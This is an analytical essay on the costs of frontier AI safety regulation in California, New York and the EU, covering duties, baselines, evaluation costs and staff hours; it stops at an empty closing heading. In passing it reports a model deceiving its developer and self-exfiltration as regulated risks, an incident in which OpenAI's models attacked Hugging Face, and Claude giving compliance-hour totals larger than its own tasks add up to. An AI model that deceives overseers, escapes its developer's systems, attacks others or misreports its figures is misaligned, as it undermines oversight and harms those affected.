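# Estimating what frontier AI safety regulation costs: audits, reporting and government budgets compared with industry spending and revenue

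## What is being costed: the duties, the companies and the baseline

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies train them. Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that require those companies to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, publish some of what they find, and report serious incidents. Legislators considering such laws want to know what they cost, as do the companies budgeting for them and the agencies enforcing them.

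Most estimates try to measure compliance cost, which is what a company spends to meet a legal duty and to show that it has done so. Two careful analysts who agree about wages and fees can still produce estimates for the same law that differ several-fold, because they may have costed different duties, considered different companies, or guessed differently about what the company would have done without the law.

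### The duties and the companies they bind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and report critical incidents. Most of the other duties, and the fines, apply to the large ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to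 eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so the cost to the industry can be estimated by multiplying one company's cost by that number.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two thresholds as California's law, but it gives developers less time to report an incident and charges large developers for the cost of oversight.

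The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, puts the compute threshold at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Act calls a model above this threshold a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.

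A voluntary Code of Practice turns that general wording into steps a company can follow, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists its ten commitments on safety and security. A company that declines to sign, as Meta has, still bears the cost of compliance. It must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and Kodama and Chen quote official guidelines under which such companies should expect more requests for information. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines under the Act at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

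| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Companies | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in group revenue | Same thresholds | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP in the EU |
| Documents | Safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model | Same, with a more detailed framework; disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Safety framework; Model Report to the AI Office |
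| Reports to government | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Serious incidents, with follow-up reports |
| Tests | Risk assessments under the company's own framework | Same | Model evaluations; under the Code, outside evaluators as well |
| Deadlines | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Internal-use summaries: normally quarterly. Framework review: yearly | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies. Disclosure statement: every two years. Otherwise as in California | Incidents: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm; final report within 60 days of resolution. Model Report: before release |
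| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Source | AGORA | New York State Senate | Kodama and Chen; European Commission |

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, with some additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026).

These duties can be grouped for costing by what triggers them. In both states, a large frontier developer bears the cost of the framework, its yearly review and the quarterly summaries, whatever it releases that year. In California, it also bears the cost of a required channel for employees' anonymous warnings, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Developers must produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, but not for a model below 10^26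 operations, even when a large developer releases it. Incident reports are required only when an incident occurs, and a developer may well go a year without filing one because both states define incidents narrowly: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

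Neither state requires an independent audit, though some bills not yet in force would. SB 1047, the broader Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the legislature dropped from the later law: yearly third-party audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, safety duties that began before training, and fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% after that. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's final text also leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts. A cost estimate from 2024 or 2025 may therefore include duties that never became law.

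The present list may not last either. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations in November 2026 for safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

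### Five kinds of cost

The most visible cost is paperwork: frameworks, model reports, quarterly summaries, incident reports, and the records behind them. A developer without a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template that follows the EU Code. Incident reporting is harder to price than the length of the form suggests, because a company pays to be ready even in a year with no incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's advice to compliance teams, recommends systems that monitor for unauthorized access to model weights and for loss of control, and procedures that can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time for New York's 72-hour deadline.

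An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and an audit is an outside party's check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. The American laws require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they took part in assessing a model, but not to hire any. The Code goes further and calls for outside evaluators, though signatories may skip them for a new model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", so there can be fewer paid evaluations than releases. Kodama and Chen list what these evaluators should have, as appropriate to the risk: deep access to the model, sometimes including a version with few safeguards, together with documentation, computing power, staff and engineering support. The developer's own engineers provide much of this, so the outside firm's fee understates the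 cost.

A rule may also make a company change its product or protect it better. Signatories of the Code must set a security goal and build defences to meet it. The goal must cover, at a minimum, non-state attackers and insider threats, including a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. The pressure is less direct in California and New York, where a company writes its own framework and the state can fine it for not complying. These changes could easily cost more than the documents. Their cost is also hard to attribute to a law, because a company has strong commercial reasons to guard its model weights anyway.

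Delay is a cost when a rule makes a model come out later. California and New York let a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the report itself imposes no waiting period. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days (about four weeks) of access before release, which may delay the launch.

Finally, governments spend money on staff who read the reports and enforce the rules. In New York, large frontier developers must cover this spending by paying proportionate shares of the expenses of the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law. Adding those payments to the office's budget would count the same dollars twice.

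Most published figures count paperwork, and some add testing and audit. Government spending usually appears separately, in budget documents and legislative analyses. Estimates seldom include product changes or delay, so a low total may be incomplete. Fines fall outside the five kinds of cost because they are penalties for breaking the law. An estimate that adds the maximum fine to the cost of compliance assumes that a company pays to comply and still breaks the law.

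### The general formula

For the costs that a company pays directly, nearly every estimate reduces to the same sum:

**Incremental cost = (hours × hourly cost) + outside fees + compute − what the company would have spent anyway**

Incremental cost is the part of compliance spending that would not have happened without the rule. It is measured against a baseline, which is what the company would have spent without the law. The hourly cost of staff should be fully loaded, so that it includes benefits, overhead and support as well as salary. To judge whether the incremental cost is large, the estimator divides it by a figure such as training cost, capital spending or revenue, and the choice can change the percentage a great deal.

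The formula works for paperwork and testing. It can also cover product changes if someone can count the engineering hours and equipment. It leaves out delay because delayed income is not spending.

Suppose two developers must follow a law that requires a safety framework, a report with each model and outside testing. One already publishes a framework and pays outside testers, while the other does neither. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

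| | Developer with existing practice | Developer starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time: 4,000 hours at $200 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Outside testers' fees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Compute for tests | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total compliance cost | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Less spending without the law | $1,700,000 | $0 |
| Incremental cost | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $1 billion |
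| Incremental cost as a share of revenue | 0.003% | 0.2% |

The wages, fees and law are the same for both developers, but the law adds almost seven times as much to the second developer's costs. As a share of revenue, the gap is nearly seventyfold. A headline figure of "$2 million per company" would give the correct total for both but greatly overstate what the law adds for the first.

Only existing spending that would satisfy the duty should be subtracted. Under both state laws, a developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card or model card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, so that work counts in full. Existing work counts for less when the duty covers models used only internally. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined a draft of SB 53 and found that no major developer published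 risk assessments for such models. The final law requires confidential summaries to the state instead of publication, but even a developer with a thorough public framework may have had to set up a new routine for those.

### Why the baseline is open to dispute

Real developers seem to be closer to the first column than the second. Brookings judged that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, and reported that Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said its requirements largely matched the company's existing practice. Both states' laws include a similar legislative finding that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The Carnegie Endowment made the same complaint about model cards, which varied in timing and content.

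A company's pledge is weaker evidence of its baseline than what it already does. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, counted 16 companies that had committed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in early 2025, and four companies that had published one. An estimator who relied on the pledges at that date would have included the cost of writing a framework in the baseline for all 16 companies and attributed none of it to a later law. An estimator who relied on published frameworks would have attributed that cost to the law for at least 12 of them.

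Existing practice can also lapse. Without a law requiring it, a company short of money or under pressure from a competitor might cut its outside testing. Suppose the first developer in the example had a 30% chance of doing so in a given year. Its outside testing costs $1,000,000 in fees and $200,000 in compute, so its expected spending without the law falls by $360,000, and the law's incremental cost rises from $300,000 to $660,000. One guess about the company's behaviour has more than doubled the estimate. Waiting for better evidence doesn't help much, because once the practice is compulsory nobody can observe whether it would have lapsed.

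The guess about what companies would have done without the law also affects estimates of its benefits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. The size of that benefit depends on how likely they were to break those commitments otherwise. The law's cost and benefit are both small if companies would have continued their current practices anyway, and larger if they would have stopped. Supporters use two baselines if they call the law nearly free because everyone already complies, yet credit it with preventing a retreat. Opponents do the same if they count the whole cost of current practice against the law, yet call it unnecessary because the practice already exists. Neither baseline can be proved, so an estimate is more useful when it gives the result under both. For the first developer, the cost is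 $300,000 if it would have kept everything up and $2 million if it would have dropped everything.

Complying with one law also changes the baseline for the others. A company that already complies with SB 53 has done most of what the RAISE Act requires. New York adds a faster incident process, some extra detail in the framework, a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the new office's expenses. Likewise, a company that signed the EU Code in 2025 had done much of the paperwork for SB 53 before that law passed. Separate estimates for the three regimes, each measured against a world with no rules, therefore add up to more than the companies will spend. An estimator who counts the laws in sequence assigns the shared cost to whichever comes first, so the combined total is more reliable than any division of it among the three.

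## Estimating the cost for one model, step by step

The clearest published use of this formula is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, a memo by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society from late 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which would have applied to every provider of a foundation model (the term then used for a general-purpose model). Negotiators replaced Article 28b before the Act passed, so the estimates don't apply to any law in force. The method is still worth learning because the memo gives nearly all its inputs, and a reader can reproduce the totals almost to the euro.

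The Future Society chose Article 28b because it was the most demanding text under consideration. It estimated only the incremental cost, counting the work it thought the article would add and leaving out things that companies already did for other reasons, such as fine-tuning a model to filter harmful speech. The estimate covers internal evaluation, external evaluation, and documentation with quality management.

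### Rebuilding the 2023 estimate

The cost of internal evaluation consists of salaries. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed that a company would need five full-time staff for three months, in addition to its existing testers. Three were operations or legal officers at €200,000 a year each, and two were specialist testers or research scientists at €424,906 each. Three months' pay for the five comes to about €362,500. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the work by a third, to four months at 10^25 FLOP and 5.33 months at 10^26, where the cost reaches about €644,000.

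External evaluation has more parts. Outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days in each month of testing. Their organization also charges a flat €30,000 for support and administration. Meanwhile the developer assigns one operations or legal officer and half a research scientist to help them. Some models fail and need a second evaluation, so the cost of one round is multiplied by one plus the chance of a repeat:

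**External evaluation = (1 + chance of a repeat) × [months × (10 × day rate + monthly pay of support staff) + flat fee]**

At 10^24 FLOP, one month of testing costs about €92,000: €27,600 for experts, €34,400 for support staff and €30,000 in flat fees. With a 10% chance that the testing is repeated, the expected cost is about €101,000. At 10^26 FLOP, testing lasts three months, so experts cost €82,800 and support staff €103,100. The flat fees remain €30,000, and one round costs €215,900 in total. The chance of a repeat rises to 90%, which brings the expected cost to about €410,000.

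The Future Society based its estimate for documentation and quality management on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act. That assessment put technical documentation for a high-risk AI system at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system (the written procedures and checks a company uses to stay compliant) at roughly €330,000. The memo uses €360,000 for a model of any size.

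| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €981,281 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €234.5 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance as a share of the total | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

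The percentages can be reproduced exactly only if the total includes the compliance cost. Dividing €823,662 by €60.7 million, which excludes that cost, gives 1.36%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The share falls because the investment grows 33-fold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, while the compliance cost grows by 70%. For a 10^26 model, compliance would have to cost about €20 million, or 14 times the estimate, to reach 1% of the investment. If only the internal evaluation estimate were wrong, that cost would have to grow about sevenfold with each tenfold increase in compute to reach 1%, rather than by a third, as The Future Society estimated.

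The percentage for smaller models is less certain. The investment figure includes the same €41.4 million for labour at every model size, which is half of what OpenAI reported spending on staff in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, labour makes up 68% of the investment. A small developer that trained such a model with a quarter of the staff would invest much less, and compliance would be about 2.7% of its total. The investment also includes the full purchase price of chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. The European Commission has put the cost of training a model at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions, far below the memo's €234 million. If training cost €50 million, the same compliance bill would be about 2% of that.

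### Testing the assumptions

The Future Society called its assumptions conservative, meaning they should push the cost up, and some of them do. The €424,906 salary was the highest it could find, from an advertisement for a post on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The Future Society also thought San Francisco salaries were two to three times those in the EU, so a European developer with local staff might have paid far less.

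Pay has changed since the 2023 figure, which is about $462,000 at the memo's exchange rate of roughly €0.92 to the dollar. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a 2026 advertisement for the same team and specialism, offers $320,000 to $850,000, which puts the 2023 figure in the lower half of the range. Salary figures can go out of date within months. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* offered $295,000 to $445,000 in February 2026 and $380,000 to $500,000 by the middle of the year.

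A larger problem is that the memo's figures cover only salaries, leaving out benefits, office costs and the company shares OpenAI offers on top of the advertised pay. At a company whose value is rising fast, those shares could be worth as much as the salary.

The Future Society based its flat fee for outside evaluators on other industries, because in 2023 academics and nonprofits did most of this testing and there was no market price to observe. The official product checks it looked at cost from €4,500 for low-voltage electrical equipment and €8,500 for approving a type of car to €50,000 for the riskiest medical devices and €55,000 for construction products. It chose €30,000, a little above the average of its examples. These comparisons are weak because an inspector of medical devices works from established standards and a known list of faults, whereas an evaluator of a frontier model often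 has to invent the test. Market prices are still hard to find, partly because evaluators may refuse payment. For example, METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face (METR, 2026).

The memo's assumptions are high for the length of outside testing and low for the number of testers. With a 90% chance of a repeat, the expected length of outside testing for a 10^26 model is 5.7 months. Published testing periods are much shorter. miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its work. METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three weeks for GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that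 model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Many developers don't disclose how long testing lasted, so these cases may not be typical, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports complaints from testers that they now get days instead of weeks.

Ten expert-days a month, however, is one person working half-time. Even with the expected repeat, outside experts spend only 57 days on a 10^26 model. Microsoft's red team, which tries to make models misbehave, put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. If each spent only five days on it, the total would be over 350 days. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it isn't an independent evaluator, but the size of its team gives an idea of what thorough testing can involve.

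The memo omits three costs entirely, including the compute used in testing and security. Testing compute was a small cost in 2023 but no longer is. Article 28b required an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout a model's life, but the memo has no separate line for it. Ten additional security engineers at a full cost of $750,000 each would add $7.5 million a year, several times the whole estimate for a 10^26 model.

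The third is the cost of changing the model, which the memo's own assumptions imply. The Future Society gave a 10^26 model a 90% chance of failing its first outside evaluation and assumed that it would always pass the second. Between the two, the developer has to find the fault, retrain the model or add safeguards, and check that the repair worked. The memo includes the cost of the second test, but not the cost of the repair or the income lost while the model's release is delayed.

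Charging €330,000 for a quality management system to every model, however, overstates the cost, because one system serves a whole company and a developer that releases several models a year doesn't build a new one each time. Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer*, a 2026 advertisement for a post in Dublin, describes one compliance programme for the EU AI Act and every other regime that applies. A senior officer paid €200,000 to €255,000 would run the programme and later build a small team.

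The Future Society also had reason to want a low estimate. It called the compliance costs negligible and recommended stricter binding rules than negotiators were then considering, for models from 10^24 FLOP upwards. I do not think this is grounds for dismissing the estimate, since the inputs are open and several of them push the estimate up. But the omissions deserve more attention than the memo's repeated use of "conservative" suggests.

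### The same sum with 2026 inputs

Nobody appears to have published a comparable cost estimate for the final EU Code of Practice. The nearest substitutes are judgements about how difficult compliance would be. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage thought that big companies should, with one exception, have little trouble complying with that draft. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study by Oxford researchers, matches passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies to each safety and security measure in a draft of the Code. It helps with the baseline by indicating which measures have some precedent, but it doesn't estimate their cost.

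The calculation below fills part of the gap by applying the memo's method to a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and adding the cost of compute. It still leaves out the costs of security, changes to the model and delay.

Salaries come from job advertisements. For researchers, the low and high cases use the ends of Anthropic's range, $320,000 and $850,000. The middle case uses $500,000, which is close to the average of the midpoints of Anthropic's range and the $380,000 to $500,000 offered in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. For operations and legal staff, OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* (2026) offers $162,000 to $240,000, and its *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* offers $330,000 to $366,000. The middle case uses $250,000, about the average for two programme managers and one lawyer at the midpoints of those ranges. The low, middle and high cases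 then add 30%, 50% and 100% to salary to estimate the fully loaded cost. These percentages are assumptions, and the value of company shares makes them uncertain.

The number of outside experts is also a guess, though the Code narrows the range. Kodama and Chen list four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The middle case assigns two experts to each risk for the Code's recommended 20 business days, or 160 expert-days. The low case keeps the memo's 30 days. The high case assigns four experts to each risk for 60 business days, or 960 expert-days. Sixty business days is about three months, which is long by past standards, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

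Evaluators recruit from the same small pool as the developers, so their day rates should roughly follow researchers' pay. A researcher who costs $750,000 a year and works 220 days costs about $3,400 a day, so the middle case uses a rate of $3,500. The same calculation gives about $7,500 in the high case. The low case keeps the 2023 rate of $3,000.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 on compute to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. A single run can mislead, so a sound test might repeat everything eight times, at about $320,000 for the nine models or $36,000 for each. This is the low case, because these were general benchmarks of coding, web use and science, and a search for dangerous behaviour can use far more compute. The middle case is the roughly $400,000 of free API credits (prepaid access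 to a company's models) that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. The high case allows $400,000 for each of the Code's four risks. Credits are valued at the price customers pay, so the developer's own cost of supplying them is probably lower.

Some tests also need materials. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The middle case includes one flaw, and the high case includes five.

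| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, full yearly cost | $415,000 | $750,000 | $1.7 million |
| Operations or legal staff, full yearly cost | $210,000 | $375,000 | $730,000 |
| Extra internal evaluation | 5 people, 3 months | 5 people, 5.33 months | 10 people, 7.11 months |
| Outside experts | 30 days at $3,000 | 160 days at $3,500 | 960 days at $7,500 |
| Length of one outside evaluation | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
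| Expected number of evaluations | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Software flaws bought | None | 1 at $75,000 | 5 at $100,000 |
| Compute for tests | $36,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| Documentation and quality management | Half a staff-year | 1 staff-year | 3 staff-years |

The internal team keeps the memo's ratio of three operations or legal officers to two researchers. In the high case, the team's 7.11 months come from extending the memo's rule to a model of 10^27 FLOP, while the doubling of its size is an assumption. The documentation estimate uses the yearly cost of operations or legal staff. One staff-year costs $375,000, which happens to be close to the memo's €360,000.

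In the middle case, 160 expert-days at $3,500 each cost $560,000. The memo's flat fee adds about $33,000, and a month of the developer's support staff adds $62,500. One evaluation costs about $655,500, and a 50% chance of repeating it raises the expected cost to about $983,000. The other lines use the same method.

| Cost for one model | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | $365,000 | $1,167,000 | $6,625,000 |
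| Outside evaluation | $174,000 | $983,000 | $14,493,000 |
| Software flaws bought | $0 | $75,000 | $500,000 |
| Compute for tests | $36,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | $105,000 | $375,000 | $2,190,000 |
| Total | $680,000 | $3,000,000 | $25,408,000 |

The middle total is about twice the memo's figure for a 10^26 model, which converts to $1.5 million. Updating pay and day rates alone would raise that figure to about $2.2 million. Most of the remaining increase comes from compute and a larger team of outside experts. The middle case is 0.14% of the memo's investment figure of almost €2 billion, and the high case is 1.2%. The high case exceeds 1% only because it combines high pay with a very large amount of outside expert time. Returning either one to its middle value would lower the total to between $13 million and $14 million, or about 0.6% of the investment.

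Public contracts suggest that the high case is extreme. The EU's AI Office offered €9.08 million in six lots for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The lots include €1.8 million for CBRN risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* explains that a consortium led by the research organization FAR.AI won the CBRN lot and must supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. In the high case, experts' time to evaluate one model once costs $1.8 million per risk, nearly as much as the AI Office set aside for all the work in the CBRN lot. The middle case's $140,000 per risk looks more plausible for a team that already has its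 tests and must apply them to a new model.

At the low end, the British government considered offers of about £64,000 for an outside review of UK AISI's risk assessment methods, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. That price covered an expert opinion on the methods but no testing of a new model.

### Which inputs matter most

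Changing one input at a time, while the others stay at their middle values, separates the guesses that matter from those that don't.

| Input changed | Total with low value | Total with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts' days and length of evaluation | $2.32 million | $7.39 million |
| Pay and day rates | $2.16 million | $5.74 million |
| Size and length of internal evaluation | $2.49 million | $4.94 million |
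| Compute for tests | $2.64 million | $4.20 million |
| Staff-years of documentation | $2.81 million | $3.75 million |
| Expected number of evaluations | $2.74 million | $3.26 million |
| Software flaws bought | $2.92 million | $3.42 million |

The estimate varies most with the amount of outside expert time, which ranges from 30 to 960 days because nobody has settled how much a frontier model needs. Doubling all salaries and day rates would add more to the middle case (about $2.5 million) than doubling the experts' days ($840,000), but an estimator can look up pay in an afternoon. The number of experts depends on how a regulator interprets words like "adequate". The Code recommends 20 business days of access but doesn't specify the size of the team, which could be two people or twenty.

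Raising the chance of a failed evaluation from 10% to 90% adds only about half a million dollars to the total. The effect is this small only because the calculation, like the memo, leaves out the cost of repairs. If each failure also occupied ten researchers for a month, at a total cost of $625,000, the same increase would add about $1 million.

Like the memo's estimate, the three totals include all of this work as an additional cost. For a developer that already arranged outside testing to the Code's standard, the middle case would fall to about $1.5 million, because it would exclude the outside evaluation, the purchased flaws and the compute. Few developers could deduct all three, since most of the testing periods on record are shorter than 20 business days.

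Multiplying the middle figure by the number of models a company releases can overstate its yearly cost. Four models a year would come to $12 million. But if three of them qualified as "similarly safe or safer" and skipped outside evaluation, and one staff-year of documentation covered all four, the total would be about $7.7 million. The developer's internal teams would account for $4.7 million of that, making its own staff time the largest item.

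## Estimating the staff time that safety reporting takes

Staff time is also the main cost of producing the documents a law requires. Estimators calculate this cost by listing the tasks the law creates, guessing how many hours each will take in the first year and in later years, and multiplying by an hourly cost. Government agencies estimate the time their own forms take in the same way, and call it burden hours. The first year takes longer because staff have to write the framework and set up procedures, which they only need to review in later years.

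Staff time is hard to estimate because writing the document is often the smallest part of the work. A New York incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it involved internal use, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. One person could write that in an hour. But engineers must first work out what happened, and lawyers must decide whether it meets the legal definition. If ten people spent 30 hours each on this, it would take 300 hours. A company would investigate a serious incident even without the law, so the law would add only some of those hours.

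### Rinehart's estimate for the RAISE Act

The only published estimate of the hours needed to comply with a state frontier safety law appears to come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In June 2025, while New York's legislature was still debating the RAISE Act, he asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how long a frontier model company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year (Rinehart, 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). He equated the first-year figure to one full-time employee.

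*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a public answer from Anthropic's model Claude, is probably one of the answers used to produce the range. Claude wrote it in the role of a compliance officer, and its highest totals, 2,800 and 1,600 hours, are almost the same as Rinehart's. The table compares its eight tasks with the final version of New York's law.

| Task in Claude's answer | First-year hours | Later hours per year | In New York's final law? |
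|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 | Yes, as the frontier AI framework |
| Record keeping | 200–300 | 100–150 | Partly |
| Publication and copies to the state | 150–200 | 60–80 | Yes, in a different form |
| Yearly outside audit | 300–400 | 200–280 | No |
| Incident reporting | 100–150 | 50–80 | Yes, with a narrower definition |
| Employee protections | 200–250 | 60–80 | No, but California has them |
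| Legal and compliance systems | 400–500 | 200–250 | Partly |
| Protocol before training starts | 150–200 | 50–75 | No |
| Actual sum of the tasks | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 | |
| Total that Claude gave | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 | |

Claude's totals are higher than the sum of the tasks it listed. The first-year total is 200 hours too high, and almost a third of the total for later years doesn't correspond to any listed task. If Rinehart took his upper figure of 1,600 hours from this answer, it should have been about 1,100. Claude also included the protocol required before training, but that requirement applied only to companies that were not yet large developers.

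The duties match an amended version of the bill, print A, which the New York State Senate has published. According to PolicyRisk's bill history, print A dates from June 3, 2025, and print B replaced it on June 9. The Senate passed the bill on June 12, the day after Rinehart's article appeared. MultiState says an amendment removed the audit duty. The dates suggest that this amendment was print B, in which case the estimate was already out of date when Rinehart published it. He also described fines of 5% to 15% of a model's compute cost, whereas print A set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, so he and Claude may have worked from different versions of the bill.

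Without the audit, the employee protections and the protocol before training, Claude's list comes to 1,250–1,750 hours in the first year and 490–680 hours a year after that. These figures can't be used as an estimate for the final law, because the law has duties that print A lacked: a transparency report with each new model, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and a disclosure statement every two years.

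### From hours to money

Rinehart's RAISE Act article gives hours but no dollar figure, and the choice of hourly rate affects the cost more than the number of hours does. The lowest rate worth considering is an official wage. Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), reports that economists working for California used a rate of $56.40 an hour to estimate the cost of new privacy rules. They got this rate by averaging the wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61).

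A frontier developer's own staff cost far more. In the middle case of the per-model estimate above, the fully loaded cost is $375,000 a year for each operations or legal employee and $750,000 for each researcher. A team with three operations or legal staff for every two researchers, each working 1,760 hours a year, costs an average of about $300 per person per hour. The table's assumed rate for an outside law firm is $1,200 an hour, based on a mix of partners and junior lawyers at a large American firm.

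| Hourly rate | First year: 1,070 hours | First year: 2,810 hours | Later year: 280 hours | Later year: 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official wage, $56.40 | $60,000 | $158,000 | $16,000 | $90,000 |
| In-house, fully loaded, $300 | $321,000 | $843,000 | $84,000 | $480,000 |
| Outside law firm, $1,200 | $1.28 million | $3.37 million | $336,000 | $1.92 million |

The highest estimate of first-year cost is 56 times the lowest. Differences in the models' estimates of hours account for a factor of 2.6, and differences in the hourly rate for a factor of 21. An analyst could report a cost of $60,000 or $3.4 million from the same set of answers, depending on which estimate of hours and which hourly rate they used.

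The official wage is unrealistically low because it leaves out benefits and overhead and reflects ordinary Californian employers. The lowest salary in OpenAI's advertisement for a compliance lawyer, $330,000, already comes to about $188 an hour. Using a law firm's rate for every hour is unrealistic too, because half of the hours Claude assigned to the protocol are for technical staff, and no company would pay a law firm to do all the work. If a developer sent a quarter of the hours to outside lawyers, the average rate would be $525 an hour, and the first year would cost between about $560,000 and $1.5 million.

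### The same method for the current laws

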